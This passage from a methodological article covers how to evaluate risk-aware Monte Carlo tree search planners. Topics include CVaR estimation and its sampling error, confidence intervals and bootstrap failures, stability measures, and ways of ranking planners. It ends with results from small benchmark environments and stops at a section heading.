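| | Trinh and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Pariente and Indelman, nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search effort | Equal simulations, 10,000 to 100,000 | Not stated | 4 seconds per step for the new planners; not explicit for the baselines |
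| Tuning | All planners, 10 seeds per environment | Not stated | Exploration constant set by a formula |
| What the baselines optimise | Mean return | Mixed, partly unclear | Mean cost |
| Tail fraction q | Tuned, 0.05 or 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tail score | Static CVaR of return | CVaR of cost | Nested CVaR of cost |

When planners are given the same number of simulations, one that does more work per simulation gets more computing time. CATSO does more work as its grid gets larger, and Trinh and colleagues found that its search time rises too. This matters a good deal when comparing two risk-aware planners but little when the baseline is UCT, because extra time only makes UCT more certain of the mean-optimal plan. Equal computing time favours planners with more efficient code, so it is safest to report results under both limits.

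All planners should also search with the same model. If one planner receives the true probabilities and another has to learn them, the comparison measures the value of knowing them.

Tuning can favour the new method even when the baselines are tuned too. For CATSO, Trinh and colleagues searched over 3,056 possible combinations of grid size (10 to 200 points), four bonus constants and four tail fractions. They also tuned the three baselines, but these all have the same exploration settings within each environment, and PowerUCT's exponent is 2 in all five environments.

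Researchers should tune risk-neutral baselines such as UCT for mean return, the quantity these planners are designed to maximise. Tuning UCT for CVaR instead may select settings that make it search badly and choose the safe option by accident.

Tuning the tail fraction q causes a further problem because Trinh and colleagues use the same q to plan and to score. Changing q changes both the planner and the measure, so a higher CVaR at q = 0.25 than at q = 0.05 may only reflect a more lenient measure. Fixing the scoring q in advance and tuning only the planner's q would avoid this.

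The objectives should match as well. Pariente and Indelman score every planner on nested CVaR, which only their new planners optimise. Their win shows that the new search optimises nested CVaR well enough to make a difference. That is a useful check on a new algorithm, but it can't show that nested CVaR is a better objective than the alternatives. Trinh and colleagues plan for nested CVaR but score planners on static CVaR, which puts their planners at a slight disadvantage wherever the two measures rank plans differently.

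The cleanest control is the new planner itself with q set to 1. CATSO then maximises the mean but keeps its histograms, random weights and larger bonus, so any difference in the tail comes from the risk level alone. CATSO differs from UCT in all of these features as well as in risk level, so a win over UCT can't be attributed to risk level alone. The nested versions of POMCPOW and PFT-DPW also differ from the originals in exploration and rollouts as well as in risk. Both studies note that their planners reduce to risk-neutral planning at q = 1, but neither includes that setting in its main comparison. Such a control is easy with Pariente and Indelman's other method, because the risk-aware and risk-neutral planners use the same search and differ only in how they compute the cost.

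## How is the tail measured, and how many episodes does that take?

Even with well-matched baselines, a comparison fails if the score is too noisy to tell two planners apart. Tail scores are especially noisy because they depend on only a few of the episodes a tester runs.

### Estimating CVaR from a list of returns

Sort the returns of n evaluation episodes from worst to best, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. The tail then holds nq episodes. If k is nq rounded up to a whole number, the estimate of CVaR is

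[ x₁ + … + x₍ₖ₋₁₎ + (nq − k + 1) · xₖ ] / (nq)

For the 20 invented returns used to introduce CVaR, this formula gives −25 at q = 0.1 and −20.5 at q = 0.12. Trinh and colleagues compute CVaR inside their planners with a version that lets returns have different weights.

A common shortcut for computing CVaR is to average every outcome at least as bad as the VaR. Zhang and colleagues define CVaR this way in their introduction, although they later give the full definition. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) uses the shortcut as its sample estimate. It works when all the outcomes differ, but it can fail badly when many are equal, as they often are in small grids. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route 200 times, scoring −50 in the four episodes where it falls and 12 in the other 196, and let q = 0.05. The worst ten episodes are four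 falls and six successes, so the CVaR is (4 × −50 + 6 × 12) / 10 = −12.8. The VaR is 12, and no episode returned more than 12, so the shortcut averages all 200 episodes and gives the ordinary mean, 10.76.

### How far off the estimate can be

In that example, the estimate is calculated from only ten episodes, and each additional fall lowers it by 6.2. If the true chance of a fall is 2 per cent, a batch of 200 episodes has four falls on average, with a standard deviation of about two. The same planner in the same environment can therefore get a CVaR of −0.4 from a batch with two falls and −25.2 from a batch with six.

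The standard error of the CVaR is about 12.3, compared with 0.6 for the mean. A standard error of 1 would take about 30,000 episodes for the CVaR and 75 for the mean. Rigter and colleagues' tree search needed 79 seconds per episode in the betting game. At that speed, 30,000 episodes would take about 27 days on one machine.

For large samples, the standard error is approximately

(standard deviation of max(v − X, 0)) / (q · √n)

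where v is the VaR. The q in the denominator is the problem. If the shortfalls below v stay equally variable, halving q doubles the error, and the tester needs four times as many episodes to compensate.

Small samples also make the tail look better than it is. With 20 episodes and q = 0.05, the estimate is the worst return. The true CVaR is −12.8, but the estimate averages −8.6 over many such batches because two in three contain no fall. With 200 episodes this bias almost disappears, but the estimate is still noisy.

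### Confidence intervals for CVaR

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved that the probability of a given error in the CVaR estimate falls exponentially as the sample grows, provided that outcomes lie within a known range. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) published other bounds. Testers mainly need the pessimistic bound, which limits how bad the true CVaR could be. Brown's requires a continuous distribution, so it does not apply to the two-route example, where the only returns are 10, 12 and −50. Thomas and Learned-Miller's does apply, but their interval widens faster as the tail gets thinner. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 makes it ten times as wide, compared with about 3.2 times for Brown's.

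Their paper originally claimed that this limit did not depend on the largest possible loss. Thomas (2020) corrected the claim in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The limit does depend on the largest possible loss, but not on the smallest. A tester who can't set a maximum on an episode's loss can't use either bound.

*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives Thomas and Learned-Miller's bounds as a special case of a more general result. Both derivations rest on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far an observed distribution is likely to be from the true one. At 95 per cent confidence, the true share of episodes at or below any given return exceeds the observed share by at most

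m = √( ln 20 / (2n) )

To get the pessimistic limit, the tester moves a share m of the probability from the best outcomes to the worst possible one, then computes the CVaR of the result. With 200 episodes, m is 8.7 per cent. At q = 0.05 this is larger than the whole tail, so the limit is the worst possible return, whatever the planner did. The limit starts to depend on the planner's returns only after about 600 episodes at q = 0.05, or 150 at q = 0.1.

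When an episode can end in only two ways, an exact binomial interval is tighter. Four falls in 200 episodes give a 95 per cent interval for the fall rate of about 0.55 to 5.0 per cent. The corresponding CVaR at q = 0.05 ranges from about 5 down to −50. That is from a fairly good result to the worst possible one, so the uncertainty comes from the small sample and not only from a conservative method of calculation.

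### Why the bootstrap struggles in the tail

The bootstrap avoids assumptions about the worst possible outcomes by reusing the data. The tester draws 200 episodes from the original 200 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes their CVaR. The tester repeats this thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval.

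A bootstrap resample cannot contain an outcome worse than the worst one observed. At a fall rate of 1 per cent, about 13 per cent of batches of 200 episodes contain no fall. For these batches, every resample has a CVaR of 12, so the bootstrap interval is from 12 to 12, while the true CVaR at q = 0.05 is −0.4.

The worst episode, which is the CVaR at q = 1/n, is a long-known extreme case of this problem. The sample maximum is a standard example of bootstrap failure in *moonboot* (2024), which describes a software package for alternative bootstraps. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) includes a short proof. A resample contains the original extreme value with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 63 per cent for large n. Most resamples therefore have the same extreme, so they don't reproduce how extremes vary between real batches.

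At a fixed q, the bootstrap improves with more episodes, but it can need many. *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall* (2018) tests bootstrap intervals for CVaR (also called expected shortfall) in simulated financial time series. With 500 observations, the intervals contained the true value 15 to 20 percentage points less often than they should have. Evaluation episodes are independent, unlike financial returns on successive days, so the gap may be different for them.

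*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper about tests of language models, found that bootstrap intervals perform poorly on small samples and that Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical ones are much more reliable. A tester can use the more reliable intervals for measures based on simple counts, such as the disaster rate in the binomial example above.

### What a record without disasters proves

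If a planner's true fall rate is p, the probability that it finishes 200 episodes without a fall is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This probability drops to 5 per cent at p = 1.49 per cent, so any lower rate is compatible with a record of no falls at 95 per cent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a shortcut for surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If n is the number of patients and is more than 30, the upper limit on the complication rate is about 3/n. This "rule of three" gives 1.5 per cent for 200 episodes.

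On the short route, a fall rate of 1.5 per cent would give a CVaR of −6.6 at q = 0.05, compared with the observed 12. The short route has the better tail only if its fall rate is below 0.16 per cent, and a tester would need about 1,860 episodes without a fall to establish that. Repeating the 200 episodes with the same random seeds would not help, because the rule applies only to independent episodes.

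### The visit count in the CVaR-MCTS guarantee

A planner has the same estimation problem inside its search tree, where it judges the tail of each action from simulations. In their first theorem, Zhang and colleagues state how many visits a node needs. If the estimated tail cost there is within the budget, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true tail cost exceeds the budget by no more than ε, once the node has

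N ≥ (2β_C² / q²) · ln(2K/δ) / ε²

visits. K is the number of separate kinds of cost, and β_C² is 2. With one cost, q = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 400 × 3.689 / 0.01, or about 148,000 visits. Trinh and colleagues used at most 100,000 simulations for a whole search, so none of their searches could have given even the root that many visits.

The proof has three gaps:

- It sets the number of samples equal to the horizon, and its last line is a minimum for the horizon. Taken literally, an episode would have to last 148,000 steps, while the experiments use 20 or 25.
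- It averages each simulation's cost over the steps, which keeps the cost between 0 and 1, but the theorem is about the sum. Over 20 steps, an error of 0.1 in the average is an error of 2 in the sum, half of the budget of 4 used in traffic. Reducing the error in the sum to 0.1 would raise the count 400-fold, to 59 million visits.
- It applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, at one fixed threshold v. It then takes the maximum error over every possible v, which that inequality does not cover.

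Two separate bounds show that 148,000 visits would be more than enough for the average cost, despite the gaps in the proof, as long as the simulations are independent draws from one distribution. For a cost between 0 and 1, the DKW inequality implies that the CVaR estimate is too low by at most m/q, so about 15,000 independent simulations are enough for the same accuracy. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a bound that shrinks when the true tail cost is small. With this bound, about 2,600 simulations are enough if the average cost in the tail is 0.2 per step, which is Zhang and colleagues' budget, and about 19,000 are enough for any tail cost.

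Trinh and colleagues point out that the values passed up to a node in a growing tree drift as the search below it changes, and their analysis has to allow for this. Early simulations at a node may follow plans that the search later drops, so the node's tail estimate mixes the risk of the final plan with that of abandoned ones.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for W-MCTS depends on the visit count, N, through its safety margin. When the estimated tail cost plus this margin is within the budget, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2/T² − 2·exp(−2ε₀²), where T is the number of simulations. For 95 per cent confidence, ε₀ must be about 1.36, which makes the margin 13.6/√N at q = 0.1. Even a plan with an estimated tail cost of zero would then need about 4,600 visits before the margin fitted within an average cost of 0.2.

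### Other measures of the tail

Testers often report simpler numbers alongside CVaR or instead of it. The table gives scores for four invented records of 200 deliveries each, all at q = 0.05. Every episode not listed in the first column had a return of 12.

| Bad episodes in the record | VaR | CVaR | Worst episode | Falls | Share below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 falls at −50 | 12 | −12.8 | −50 | 4 | 2% |
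| 4 falls at −500 | 12 | −192.8 | −500 | 4 | 2% |
| 10 stumbles at −12.8 | −12.8 | −12.8 | −12.8 | 0 | 5% |
| 20 stumbles at −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 10% |

VaR gives the two records with falls a perfect score, because falls make up less than 5 per cent of the episodes. A planner that maximised VaR could accept a disaster of any severity if its probability stayed below q. VaR is still useful beside CVaR, because a large gap between the two means that a few very bad episodes dominate the tail.

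A count of disasters is easy to understand and has well-tested confidence intervals, but it ignores severity and any event that doesn't meet the designer's definition of a disaster. A robot that stops at the top of the stairs and never delivers anything has a count of zero, as does one that stumbles in every episode but never falls.

The worst episode depends on how many episodes the tester runs. If a planner falls in 1 per cent of episodes, 82 per cent of batches of 20 episodes contain no fall, compared with 13 per cent of batches of 200, so a tester can improve the result by running fewer episodes. Two planners' worst episodes are comparable only if both planners ran the same number of episodes, and even then one unlucky episode can decide the ranking.

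The share of episodes over a cost budget suits constrained planners. Zhang and colleagues report it for their hazard grid, where they sort trajectories into safe, mildly violating and severely violating. The share does not reflect differences in cost within the budget. It also gives the planner no reason to limit further damage once an episode is over budget, though a separate class for severe violations partly corrects this. Limiting the share is a weaker constraint than limiting CVaR. If the CVaR of cost at q = 0.1 is within the budget, at most a tenth of episodes can exceed it, but a planner that exceeds the budget in only a tenth of episodes can still have a CVaR far above it.

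CVaR also loses information. It gives the same score to four falls at −50 and ten stumbles at −12.8, although a hospital or an airline might care very much about the difference. The choice of q can reverse a ranking here. At q = 0.25, the four falls at −50 score 7.04 and rank above the 20 stumbles at −8, which score 4.0.

### Measuring rarer events

When disasters are too rare to count, extreme-value methods can estimate the far tail from moderately bad episodes. They fit a curve to the outcomes beyond a high threshold and extrapolate from it. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) tests such a method at q = 0.002. With 50,000 samples, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value about as often as they should for most distributions, but only 73 per cent of the time for one. The method assumes that the tail continues smoothly, which fails for a staircase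 because a −50 can't be extrapolated from a record of successful deliveries at 12.

Importance sampling makes the disaster more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the true chance of a fall is 0.1 per cent. The tester raises it to 10 per cent, runs 200 episodes and sees about 20 falls. Falls were 100 times more likely than they should be, so each counts as a hundredth of a fall, and the estimated rate is 20 × 0.01 / 200 = 0.1 per cent. The standard error of the rate is 0.02 percentage points, and the CVaR at q = 0.1 is 11.38 with a standard error of 0.13. Ordinary simulation would need about 22,000 episodes for the same precision.

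This only works if the tester knows the true probabilities and can change them, which is easy in a hand-written grid and often hard in a traffic simulator. The planner must keep searching with the original probabilities, or it will become more cautious than it would be in use. The altered simulator also has to make the main causes of failure more common. If the tester increases the wind but most falls come from a faulty sensor, the 200 episodes may contain few sensor faults. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the tester will have no sign of the error.

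Long episodes are harder to handle because the corrections for each step multiply. If each of 25 steps has a 0.1 per cent chance of a slip and the tester raises it to 10 per cent, only 7 per cent of episodes have no slip, and each of those has a weight of 13.6. A few episodes then dominate the estimate, which was the original problem. The tester can avoid much of this by raising the probability only at the steps where a slip leads to disaster, but has to know which steps those are.

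Adaptive stress testing treats the environment as an opponent that chooses disturbances, such as gusts or the movements of other vehicles, and searches for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator has to provide the likelihood of the chosen disturbance at each step and indicate whether a failure has occurred. The search rewards more likely disturbances. If the episode ends without a failure, there is usually also a penalty equal to the miss distance, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). Near misses are therefore penalised less, which directs the search towards failures. MCTS can run this search, so the same kind of algorithm can control both the car and the traffic meant to make it crash.

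*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and found several categories of near mid-air collision. A differential version searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older TCAS system did not. A tester could use it to look for situations in which a risk-aware planner fails but UCT does not, which a table of averages can't show.

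The search returns an example of a failure, and the probability of that example is not the disaster rate. Suppose one sequence of gusts that causes a fall has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 500 other such sequences each have a probability of 1 in 100,000. The search aims for the single likeliest sequence, but the others together account for a 0.5 per cent chance of a fall, 50 times as much. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) defines the objective as maximising the probability of one trajectory that ends in a failure. A search that finds no failure doesn't give an upper limit on the rate either, since it may have missed some. To estimate the rate, the tester can use importance sampling to simulate the disturbances from the search more often, and run ordinary episodes to check for failures that the search missed.

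## How are reward, stability and tail-robustness reported together?

A good CVaR is only one of the things that researchers claim for their planners. Zhang and colleagues, for example, claim higher rewards and better stability as well as robust control of the tail. "Stability" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a planner can have one kind without the others:

- between runs: repeating the whole experiment with a new random seed gives about the same result
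- between episodes: one fixed policy gets about the same return each time
- during search or training: the result improves steadily as the planner gets more simulations or experience
- speed of convergence: the planner soon reaches its final level

In Two-Level Risky Treasure, Trinh and colleagues report a standard deviation of zero for UCT's CVaR over 50 runs. UCT is this stable between runs because it gambles every time, but its individual episodes return either 500 or −10, with a standard deviation of about 250. Zhang and colleagues use "stability" in a fifth sense, describing "clear instability" in baselines whose cost stays high for a long time, even though the outcome of a planner that crashes in every episode doesn't vary.

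### Measures of stability

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed measures for every meaning in the list except speed. For each kind of stability, they used the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) to measure spread and at least one CVaR measure for the tail.

| Kind of stability | Measure of spread | Measure of the tail |
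|---|---|---|
| During training | Interquartile range of the changes between checkpoints | CVaR of those changes, and of the drops from the best score so far |
| Between runs | Interquartile range of the runs' scores | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Between episodes | Interquartile range of the episodes' returns | CVaR of the episodes' returns |

The measure of spread during training uses changes in score rather than the scores themselves, so steady improvement doesn't count as instability. The two tail measures, the largest single drop and the largest drop from the best score so far, differ when small losses add up. If a run scores 0, 4, 8, 6, 7, 3 and 9 at successive checkpoints, the first is 4 and the second is 5. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) uses the drop from the best score so far to find algorithms that suddenly forget what they have learned.

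A tree search has no training, but the same measures work if simulation budgets replace training checkpoints. A search that picks the safe route after 10,000 simulations and the short one after 20,000 has regressed, just as a trained planner can between checkpoints. Trinh and colleagues evaluate their planners at several budgets, so they already have the data to measure this.

Chan and colleagues ran five training algorithms on simulated robots, 30 times per task. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, but both did relatively badly on measures of reliability between episodes. The two performed about equally well, yet SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training. A high score doesn't guarantee stability, so stability has to be measured separately.

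A measure taken across runs can hide tail risk, so it should be chosen with care. Suppose that in 30 runs of the two-route example, at p = 2 per cent, a planner settles on the safe route 27 times and on the short route three times. The three short-route runs are the dangerous ones, but they have the highest mean returns, so the CVaR of the runs' mean returns at q = 0.1 is 10, which hides the danger. If the tester first computes the CVaR of each run's episodes, the worst three runs score −0.4. Averaging the 30 CVaRs gives 8.96, which nearly hides the danger again.

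### Standard deviation and standard error

Studies usually report the spread between runs as a ± value after the score. This value can be either the standard deviation s, which measures how much the runs differ, or the standard error s/√n for n runs, which measures how precisely their mean is estimated. More runs shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation. With 30 runs, the standard error is about 5.5 times smaller than the standard deviation.

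Suppose two planners have mean rewards of 0.80 ± 0.05 and 0.77 ± 0.05 over 30 runs each.

| Meaning of ± 0.05 | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.056 |
| Standard error | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.17 |

The first planner is probably better on the first reading, but on the second the experiment doesn't show which is better. Comparing the planners' separate intervals can also mislead. On the first reading, those intervals are about 0.78 to 0.82 and 0.75 to 0.79, which overlap slightly even though the interval for the difference excludes zero.

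Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations in their table of traffic results and standard errors in their curves, for the same 30 runs. A reader who doesn't check the captions could think the curves are several times more precise than the table. Trinh and colleagues report standard deviations. Their paper includes the checklist of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Under the checklist, authors should make clear whether error bars show standard deviations or standard errors, and should avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative number of disasters.

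When the score is a CVaR, the standard deviation between runs also includes chance variation from the evaluation episodes. For the short route at p = 2 per cent, with 200 episodes and q = 0.05, this variation alone produces the standard deviation of about 12.3 calculated earlier. A tester can estimate it by scoring one fixed policy on many fresh batches of episodes, then subtract its variance from the observed variance between runs. If the observed standard deviation were 13, real differences between runs would have a standard deviation of only about √(13² − 12.3²) = 4.2.

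### Current practice for intervals

The usual way of reporting uncertainty comes from deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five published algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then sampled small sets of those runs to see what a typical study would have found. Most studies used between 3 and 10 runs. Estimating the median score across games well enough took closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were sufficient.

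Since few groups can do that many runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each task so that every task keeps its weight. With only three runs, the intervals were still too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap as the default, with a check on whether the data suit a more powerful method such as Student's t. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) describes the stratified version as a standardised way to report performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed an anecdote and favours bootstrap intervals for comparisons across tasks.

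*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies Chan and colleagues' measures, including CVaR over repeated episodes of a fixed policy, to agents trained to defend computer networks.

The interquartile mean, a popular recommendation from Agarwal and colleagues, is poorly suited to measuring tail risk. It averages the middle half of the scores so that a few extreme ones can't distort the result, but this discards the worst quarter. If 7 of 30 runs produced a robot that fell in every episode, the interquartile mean would be the same as if those runs had been mediocre. Agarwal and colleagues' performance profile is a better choice here because it plots the share of runs that score above each possible threshold, so the seven bad runs stay visible.

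Comparing many planners in many environments also produces false winners. Trinh and colleagues compare two new planners with three baselines in five environments, making 30 comparisons for each measure. If all the planners were equally good, a 5 per cent significance threshold would give 1.5 apparent differences on average. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.17 per cent. Chan and colleagues prefer a milder correction that limits the share of false differences among those reported.

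### Speed of convergence

Zhang and colleagues measure convergence speed as the number of steps a planner needs to reach 95 per cent of its final reward. They don't say whether a step is a simulation, an episode or a checkpoint. They list several baselines as "NaN" (not a number). By the stated definition, a run with a positive final reward always reaches 95 per cent of it by the end, so there must be a further rule. Perhaps the reward has to stay above that level, in which case a run that never settles would have no convergence time.

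Leaving runs that never settle out of the average settling time can make an unreliable planner look better than a reliable one. Suppose one planner settles after 20 steps in 10 runs and never settles in the other 20, while a second settles after 25 steps in all 30. The first has the better average only because the calculation drops two-thirds of its runs. The tester should report the share of runs that settled along with the time they took.

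Measuring each planner against its own final reward causes another problem, because a planner that ends badly has a lower target. One that ends at 0.40 might reach 95 per cent of that, 0.38, after 10 steps. Another that ends at 0.80 might pass 0.38 after 8 steps but take 30 to reach its own target of 0.76. The second is ahead throughout, yet by this measure it takes three times as long. The measure also fails for negative returns, because 95 per cent of −10 is −9.5, which is better than the final result. A common target for all planners, such as a reward of 0.6 held for ten checkpoints, avoids both problems.

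### Testing tail-robustness

Tail-robustness is how good the tail result remains when the environment departs from the planner's model. The earlier example of a planner with a wrong model covered a single error in the chance of a fall. A fuller test tries several:

1. Fix the planner's model, its settings and the q used for scoring.
2. Choose the changes in advance, for example a disaster that is 2, 5 and 10 times as likely as the model assumes.
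3. Run the planner in each changed environment without updating its model, and measure the CVaR again.
4. Run a copy of the planner that has the correct model each time, for comparison.

The last step separates the effect of a bad decision from that of a harsher environment, which can lower the tail result of even the best plan. In the two-route example, a planner whose model gives a 0.2 per cent chance of a fall takes the short route at q = 0.1.

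| True chance of a fall | CVaR of the planner | CVaR with the correct model | Loss from the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10.76 | 10.76 | 0 |
| 0.4% | 9.52 | 10 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 5.8 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 2% | −0.4 | 10 | 10.4 |

The planner's choice is no longer the best once falls are about 1.6 times as likely as it assumes. A more cautious planner that treats every fall as three times as likely as its model predicts would take the safe route and score 10 in every row. But when the model is right, the cautious planner's CVaR is 0.76 lower and its mean return about 1.9 lower than the first planner's, so a fair report also includes the unchanged environment.

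A tester can calculate beforehand how much a change could lower a planner's CVaR. Pariente and Indelman use the fact that CVaR moves by at most the range of outcomes, divided by q, times the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Outcomes on the short route have a range of 62, and raising the chance of a fall from 0.2 to 2 per cent creates a gap of 0.018. The limit is therefore 62 × 0.018 / 0.1 = 11.16, which is exactly how far the planner's CVaR falls between the first row and the last.

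If the planner were given the new probability before searching, the test would only measure its risk control in a second environment. Tests should also vary the severity of the disaster. If a fall returned −500 and the planner still used −50, its CVaR would be 1.76 even with the right probability.

Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for W-MCTS that is meant to hold under shifts of this kind. Their evidence for robustness in the hazard grid is a narrower band around the CVaR curve, but the band's width measures stability between runs. They describe no experiment in which they changed the environment without changing the planner's model.

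### Combining the measures

Suppose a tester compares three delivery planners, called Parked, Careful and Bold, and records reward and cost separately. Parked never leaves the depot. Careful earns a reward of 10 in every episode and falls in 0.2 per cent of them. Bold earns 12 and falls in 2 per cent. Each fall adds 50 to the cost.

| Planner | Mean reward | Average cost | Tail cost, q = 0.1 | Standard deviation of cost between episodes | Tail cost if falls are three times as likely |
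|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Bold | 12 | 1 | 10 | 7.0 | 30 |

A table like this, with an interval in each cell, loses the least information and lets readers apply their own priorities, but only to the measures it includes. Trinh and colleagues list the CVaR of return, the number of disasters and the error in the planner's own estimate, but not the mean return. Readers therefore can't check the paper's conclusion that the risk-neutral planners remain competitive on mean return, or see how much mean return the risk-aware planners give up for their better tails. Zhang and colleagues list reward, average cost and tail cost together.

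Another option is to plot mean return against CVaR. The tester runs the planner at several risk levels, scores every version at the same q and joins the points. In the earlier three-route test of degrees of caution, with p = 2 per cent and scoring at q = 0.05, a planner set to q = 1 takes the short route, with a mean of 10.76 and a CVaR of −12.8. At q = 0.5 it takes the intermediate route (10.45 and 9.5), and at q = 0.05 the safe one (10 and 10). Switching from the short route to the intermediate one lowers the mean by 0.31 and raises CVaR by 22.3. Switching from there to the safe route lowers the mean by 0.45 and raises CVaR by only 0.5. If one planner's curve lies above another's everywhere, it is better at every level of caution, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on how much risk the user accepts. The plot doesn't always identify a single best planner. It couldn't rule out Parked,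 Careful or Bold, for example, because none of them is beaten on both reward and tail cost.

The tester can rank planners by setting a budget and counting a planner's reward only if its tail cost is within that budget. This suits planners that work under a constraint. With a budget of 2, Careful wins. But the tester can only estimate the tail cost, and under a strict limit a small error can disqualify a planner. In a batch of 200 episodes, a single fall raises Careful's estimate to 2.5, so Careful would exceed the budget in about a third of such batches, although its true tail cost is half the budget. With 10,000 episodes, it would almost never exceed it.

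The tester could also rank by the tail first and use the mean to break ties, a rule adapted from Rigter's proposal for choosing among plans with equally good CVaR. Parked wins if the tail is measured on cost. But Rigter's proposal uses the return, which includes the reward that Parked fails to earn. If the return is reward minus cost, Careful wins with a CVaR of 9, compared with 2 for Bold and 0 for Parked. Exact ties are rare in estimated values, so the tester also has to decide how close two results must be to count as equal.

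The last method combines the measures into one score, such as reward − w × tail cost. Bold scores highest if w is below about 0.22, Careful if it is between 0.22 and 10, and Parked if it is above 10. Some studies rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't avoid the choice of w. If the tester divides each quantity by its highest value among the planners and subtracts cost from reward, Careful scores 0.73 and the other two score 0. Suppose a fourth planner is added that earns 12 but falls twice in a tenth of its episodes, for a tail cost of 100. Adding this worse planner raises Bold to 0.90 and Careful to 0.82, which puts Bold in the lead.

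| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Bold | Careful | Parked |
| Tail cost, then mean reward | Parked | Careful | Bold |
| CVaR of return | Careful | Bold | Parked |
| Reward, if average cost is at most 2 | Bold | Careful | Parked |
| Reward, if tail cost is at most 2 | Careful | Parked | Bold fails |
| The same, with falls three times as likely | Parked | Careful fails | Bold fails |
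| Reward − 0.1 × tail cost | Bold | Careful | Parked |
| Reward − 20 × tail cost | Parked | Careful | Bold |

Each planner comes first under at least two methods, so a researcher who chooses the method after seeing the results can choose the winner. Parked has no spread between runs or episodes, converges at once and keeps the same tail however likely falls become, so any score that gives points for stability or robustness will favour it. A minimum reward of 5, set in advance, would exclude it. When falls are three times as likely, no remaining planner would meet the budget, and the tester should report that instead of naming a winner.

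## What have comparisons in small environments found?

Trinh and colleagues tested their CVaR planners, CATSO and PATSO, against the risk-neutral planners UCT, MaxUCT and PowerUCT in five small environments. Every planner started from the same state, with the same search depth and rollout policy, and ran 10,000 to 100,000 simulations, depending on the environment. In each environment, they ran every planner with 50 random seeds and scored each run on 200 evaluation episodes.

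The table gives the results at the largest simulation budget. The value gap is the exact nested CVaR of the best plan minus the planner's estimate of it, so lower is better. The ± values are standard deviations between runs, and disaster counts are averages per 200 episodes.

| Environment | Measure | UCT | MaxUCT | PowerUCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Treasure | Value gap | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
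| | CVaR of return | −10 ± 0 | −10 ± 0 | −10 ± 0 | 2 ± 0 | 2 ± 0 |
| | Disasters | 119.84 | 120.24 | 120.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Road network | Value gap | 7.57 | 7.56 | 7.57 | 1.43 | 5.06 |
| | CVaR of return | −31.70 ± 1.23 | −31.64 ± 1.28 | −31.74 ± 1.21 | −31.37 ± 1.42 | −28.24 ± 0.32 |
| | Disasters | 2.78 | 3.36 | 3.28 | 3.36 | 0 |
| Risky Shortcut | Value gap | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 0.53 | 2.75 |
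| | CVaR of return | −14.55 ± 7.48 | −13.95 ± 7.70 | −13.30 ± 8.10 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| | Disasters | 8.08 | 7.92 | 7.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting Game | Value gap | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| | CVaR of return | −16.00 ± 0.01 | −15.98 ± 0.03 | −16.00 ± 0.00 | −5.61 ± 5.63 | −13.71 ± 2.41 |
| | Disasters | 21.12 | 23.06 | 22.70 | 2.02 | 8.46 |
| Guarded Maze | Value gap | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.125 | 0.012 | 0.033 |
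| | CVaR of return | −0.132 ± 0.049 | −0.136 ± 0.051 | −0.135 ± 0.050 | −0.042 ± 0.001 | −0.039 ± 0.000 |
| | Disasters | 61.70 | 60.04 | 61.74 | 1.32 | 0 |

### The clear wins

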